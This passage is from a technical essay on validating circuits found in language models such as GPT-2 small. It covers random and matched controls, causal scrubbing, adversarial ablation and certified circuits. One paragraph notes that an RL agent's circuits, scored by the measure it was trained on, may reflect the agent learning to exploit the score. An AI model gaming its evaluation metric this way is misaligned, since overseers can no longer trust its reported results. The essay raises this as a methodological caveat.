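The agent's circuits for seven new tasks had 480 to 1,175 edges. Six of these tasks had published circuits, and the agent recovered every named component on four of them, 11 of 12 on subject–verb agreement and 7 of 8 on acronyms. Ablating the agent's circuits left faithfulness between −0.05 and 0.04, and the random subgraphs scored 0.00 on every task.

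Recovery is the only check that uses information from outside the score, but it is easy to pass in circuits this large. Each head in GPT-2 small is an endpoint of at least 412 of the 32,491 edges. A random set of 480 edges would touch nearly all 144 heads, because it would miss a given head only about 0.2% of the time. The agent's edges are not random and may involve far fewer heads. Recovery is more impressive if the circuit leaves out most of the heads that the check isn't looking for, but the recovery rate does not count those heads.

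The necessity check would not detect component 1 in the three-component example. The specificity check is also lenient if the random edges come from the whole graph. A set of 600 such edges has about a 6 in a million chance of keeping any particular chain of three edges, and many of its edges will not lie on a complete path from input to output. Random circuits made from complete paths, like those that Shi and colleagues use, are a fairer comparison.

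*MechRL* also compares the agent's circuit with a stronger baseline, a circuit made of the same number of top-ranked EAP-IG edges. The agent's circuit was at least as faithful on nine of ten tasks. Between 30% and 50% of its edges ranked too low to be in the baseline, and deleting those edges reduced faithfulness on nine tasks, so the agent does more than copy the ranking it starts from. However, *MechRL* scores both circuits with the measure it trained the agent on, so the comparison cannot show whether the agent found a better mechanism or learned to exploit the score.

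### Controls that match the search

Even a well-connected random circuit is a weak comparison, because nobody selected it for its score. Suppose the faithfulness scores of useless circuits are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Only about one in 100,000 would score above 0.43, so a circuit with that score would almost certainly beat 100 random ones. But a search that tried 100,000 useless circuits would find a score that high more often than not. Gradient descent can find high scores much more efficiently than random guessing, which makes the comparison even less fair to the random circuits.

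The choice of control can change whether a circuit looks specific to its task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used EAP-IG to find circuits of heads and whole MLPs for six tasks in five models. On five of the tasks, ablating the circuit generally reduced accuracy more than ablating a random set with the same number of heads and MLPs. But ablating a circuit found for another task reduced accuracy almost as much, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. The search had mostly found components that matter for many tasks. Circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, and many of their shared components were MLPs.

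A search over individual MLP neurons did find circuits that were more specific to their task, although few neurons recurred across prompts. In both cases, comparing a circuit with others from the same search was more informative than comparing it with random sets. But those other circuits came from real tasks, so this control tests whether a circuit is specific to its task and doesn't measure how high a search can score when there is nothing to find.

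For that, the same search has to run where no mechanism for the task exists. Drori's nonsense task did this in a trained network, and Cao and colleagues trained masks on a BERT with random weights. A full control would have four features:

1. It uses the same search method, ablation, circuit size and number of prompts as the real search.
2. It gets the same amount of tuning. If researchers try 256 settings on the real task and report the best, they do the same for each control.
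3. It includes many nonsense tasks or many untrained copies of the network, because one control could do unusually well or badly.
4. It scores the circuits on held-out prompts, so that memorising the prompts used in the search does not help.

If the real search had no more chance of success than 99 control searches, its circuit would outscore all of theirs by luck only once in 100 experiments. A search that minimises KL divergence selects a circuit to match the network's predictions, but an untrained network's predictions are unrelated to the task. A control that uses an untrained network would therefore need target predictions from elsewhere, such as the trained network's predictions or probabilities that follow an invented rule.

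The two types of control err in opposite directions. On a nonsense task, the search can reuse features the network has learned, as Drori's circuit probably did with the gender of names, so the control may score well for reasons other than luck. An untrained network has no learned features, so a control that uses one may underestimate what selection can achieve in a trained network.

A circuit can outscore both controls and still not be the one the network uses. The search may have exposed a mechanism that other components normally suppress, and controls without that mechanism would score lower.

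### Causal scrubbing

Tests of the score alone do not show whether people have described a circuit correctly. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests a hypothesis about what each part of the circuit represents by swapping values that should be interchangeable if the hypothesis is correct.

Suppose that a network receives three numbers, which components A, B and C process before passing their results to D. The hypothesis is that A checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks whether the second is, and D checks whether either is. C and the third number should be irrelevant. For the input (5, 6, 7), a simplified version of the test works as follows:

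1. Choose another input whose first number is above 3, such as (8, 0, 4), and take A's value from it.
2. Choose an input whose second number is above 3, such as (1, 9, 2), and take B's value from it.
3. Take C's value from any input.
4. Let D compute its output from these values and measure the loss.

The full algorithm works backwards from the output and also replaces the irrelevant inputs to A and B. It repeats this for many inputs and compares the average loss with the intact network's. If A responds to the exact size of the first number, replacing its value for 5 with its value for 8 may change the answer, even though A belongs in the circuit. Ordinary ablation of everything outside the circuit would not reveal that A is mislabelled, because it does not test the label.

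Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. Two versions of the hypothesis, each describing part of the mechanism in detail, recovered 88% and 84% of the model's performance. A version with both descriptions recovered 72%. The usual simple account of induction heads recovered only 35% in a two-layer model on text where repeating an earlier pattern is likely to help. The test helped the researchers improve this incomplete account, which recovered 86% after they added several routes for information and let the head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one.

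The method is strict because it makes every replacement that the hypothesis allows at once. A more detailed hypothesis usually allows more replacements, so small mistakes can add up. The method also takes a lot of computation. Testing the most detailed hypothesis about parentheses on a single input meant combining values from up to 51 inputs. People also have to specify beforehand what every relevant part represents, which an automated search does not do for them. Suitable inputs may not exist either. For example, if a component represents a continuous quantity, there may be no two inputs in the dataset with exactly the same value.

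One of the method's developers later wrote that few researchers had built on it because it is awkward to implement and makes explanations look bad. The developer thought the explanations deserved their low scores, which contributed to the team's decision to stop working on interpretability. But another researcher applied the test to a published account of how a small network performs modular arithmetic and found that the account held up well.

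Causal scrubbing can still accept a false explanation. In the three-component example, suppose the hypothesis is that component 1 identifies the prompt and the others are irrelevant. The test sets components 2 and 3 to their values on a randomly chosen prompt. The network then always answers correctly on A and does so half the time on B. Its accuracy is 75%, compared with 50% for the intact network, so anyone looking only for a loss of performance would accept the explanation. Redwood Research acknowledges that this problem can arise when components suppress a useful rule.

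The test also cannot separate two features that always agree in the data, because swaps that preserve one also preserve the other. The two pronoun rules, for example, always agree on Drori's opposite-gender prompts. Redwood Research suggests that an opponent could expose some omissions by adding to the hypothesis whichever detail changes the result most.

### Letting an opponent choose the ablation

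In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers make an opponent part of the search. For each of the simple parts into which they split the model's weight matrices, a second network estimates an importance *g* at each token position, from 0 to 1. The program then multiplies each part by a mask value *m*, where

*g* ≤ *m* ≤ 1

A part with an importance of 1 must stay intact. A part with an importance of 0 can be removed, left intact or set anywhere in between. The search minimises the total importance while keeping the KL divergence low for all permitted mask values. Most searches test a circuit only with everything outside it removed, which is a single setting of the masks.

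There are too many settings to test them all, so the researchers sample them in two ways. Stochastic ablation chooses the mask values at random. Adversarial ablation adjusts them by gradient ascent to raise the divergence as much as it can.

The earlier example with four components shows how this defeats cancellation. Components 1 and 4 both distinguish prompt A from prompt B, but component 2 cancels component 1, so the network's answers depend on component 4. Under zero ablation, the circuit of components 1 and 3 and the circuit of components 3 and 4 both match the network's outputs, +1.2 on A and −0.8 on B. An opponent has three other settings to choose from:

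| Excluded components | Circuit of 1 and 3: output on A, B | Circuit of 3 and 4: output on A, B |
|---|---|---|
| All removed | +1.2, −0.8 | +1.2, −0.8 |
| Only component 2 left in | +0.2, +0.2 | +1.2, −0.8 |
| Only the other excluded component left in | +2.2, −1.8 | +2.2, −1.8 |
| All left in | +1.2, −0.8 | +1.2, −0.8 |

For the circuit of components 1 and 3, the opponent leaves component 2 in and removes component 4. Component 2 then cancels component 1, so the circuit gets prompt B wrong. The circuit of components 3 and 4 gives the right answer whatever the opponent chooses, but its outputs are too large when the opponent leaves in component 1 without component 2. To match the network's outputs under every choice, the circuit must also include component 2, which cancels component 1 whenever component 1 is left in. The stricter test therefore rejects the false circuit but also requires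 the true one to include an extra component.

An opponent should also expose circuits that rely on layer normalisation to amplify their signal, which Drori tried to prevent by freezing its divisors. The opponent can leave in parts of the model that enlarge the residual stream without favouring the right answer, so that normalisation shrinks the circuit's signal again.

If each excluded component were either on or off, random choices would find the harmful setting in this example about a quarter of the time. But if a failure requires a particular combination of 20 components, random choices would find it about once in a million attempts. Gradient ascent can find it much sooner because it moves towards settings that increase the divergence.

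An opponent can also be too powerful. Suppose that 1,000 excluded parts each raise or lower the right answer's lead by 0.1, at random on each prompt. An opponent that chooses separately for each prompt can remove the helpful half and leave in the harmful half, which lowers the lead by about 50 and would break almost any circuit, including the one the network uses. If the opponent has to make the same choice for 100 prompts, most of these chance effects average out and it can lower the lead by only about 4. A part that consistently cancels something in the circuit still does full damage. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* likewise makes the opponent share its choices across a batch of 128 text sequences when testing the finished decomposition.

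The decomposition withstood random ablation fairly well. An average of 205 parts had an importance above zero at each token position, about 2% of those in use. With the rest ablated at random, the loss on new text was 2.84, compared with 2.71 for the original model. The adversarial search did more damage the longer it ran. The KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.84 after 80 and 25.3 after 160, so the decomposition is not robust to a long search. The team notes that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable, so researchers still have to decide how strong the search should be.

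They also compared their method with transcoders, which imitate a model's MLPs. When both were trained directly on the model's output, neither was clearly better overall, but the transcoders overfitted to their training objective while their decomposition did not. This suggests that training against many different ablations helps a circuit still score well when the test changes.

An opponent cannot detect that a circuit is missing a backup component. In the example where the score is min(*a* + *b*, 1), a circuit with only *b* scores 1 whether the opponent removes *a* or leaves it in, even though the circuit omits half of what the network can use. The opponent tests whether the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour when the rest of the network varies, so completeness needs a separate test.

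### Certified Circuits: stability when the data change

None of these tests limits how much the circuit depends on the particular examples used in the search. To reduce this dependence, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, run the same search on many random subsets of the dataset, deleting each example with probability *p* in each run. After 1,000 runs, a component enters the circuit if it appeared in more than a share τ of them, with an allowance for sampling error. Components whose appearance varies too much between runs are left undecided and stay out of the circuit.

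The guarantee covers a limited number of edits to the dataset. One edit adds, removes or replaces one example. The number of edits it covers is

*r* = log(1.5 − τ) / log *p*, rounded down

In the main experiments on images, *p* is 0.6 and τ is 0.95, so *r* is 1. If someone adds an image, each run deletes it with probability 0.6, and a run that deletes it is the same as a run on the original dataset. The new image can therefore affect only 40% of runs. A neuron that appeared in more than 95% of runs before will still appear in more than 55%, which is a majority.

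Anani and colleagues make the stronger claim that the decision itself stays the same, but this does not follow from the formula. Suppose a search includes a neuron unless one particular image is present. On a dataset without that image, the neuron appears in every run. Adding the image lowers the rate to 60%, below the 95% threshold, so this single edit makes the neuron undecided and removes it from the circuit.

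A guarantee that covers more edits requires deleting more examples in each run. With τ at 0.95, covering 59 edits means deleting about 99% of them, which is practical only for large datasets. Reusing calculations between runs keeps the extra computation to about 2.4 times that of a single search.

The experiments used the image classifier ResNet-101 and the language model GPT-2 small. The base search for ResNet-101 ranked neurons and zero-ablated those it did not keep. The base search for GPT-2 small was EAP-IG. "Shifted" data differ from the data used in the search, and size is the share of components kept.

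| Data | Whole network: accuracy | Ordinary circuit: accuracy (size) | Certified circuit: accuracy (size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% (70%) | 95% (34%) |
| ImageNet-A, shifted | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |
| OOD-CV, shifted | 20% | 73% (40%) | 93% (27%) |
| ImageNet-C, shifted | 57% | 72% (70%) | 92% (42%) |
| ImageNet-O, shifted | 81% | 93% (70%) | 98% (42%) |
| IOI | 100% | 100% (30%) | 100% (13%) |
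| IOI, shifted | 98% | 99% (80%) | 100% (49%) |
| Harder IOI | 100% | 100% (20%) | 100% (12.5%) |
| Harder IOI, shifted | 79% | 85% (30%) | 91% (30%) |
| Greater-Than | 100% | 100% (4%) | 100% (1%) |
| Greater-Than, shifted | 100% | 100% (4%) | 100% (0.8%) |

On ImageNet, certified circuits were more accurate and had 52% fewer components. In GPT-2 small, they had 38–75% fewer edges on the original tasks without losing accuracy, although Anani and colleagues tuned *p* and τ for each language task and reported the best result. In a circuit for digital watches, the certified neurons responded to watch faces and dials, while many of the rejected ones responded to hands and wrists.

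The image results are poor evidence of faithfulness. On ImageNet-A, the network is right 7% of the time and the certified circuits are right 94% of the time, so the circuits disagree with the network on most images. The measure also tests each class's circuit only on images of that class, so a circuit that labelled every picture "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. Running the crocodile circuit on other images would show whether it recognises crocodiles or is merely biased towards that label. The reductions in GPT-2 small are easier to interpret because the network is nearly always right on most of those tasks, but accuracy does not show that a circuit reaches its answers the same way the network does.

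Certification removes edges that a search selects inconsistently, so it doesn't remove an artefact that the search finds every time. If ablation always makes the same false circuit score well, that circuit will be certified. Certification could likewise accept Drori's wrong pronoun rule if every IOI prompt in the dataset has two people of opposite genders, because adding a single same-gender prompt would hardly affect the search.

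Certification can also discard real parts of a mechanism. Suppose either of two edges is enough for the task, and the search keeps each in about half of the runs. Both edges then remain undecided, so the certified circuit contains neither.
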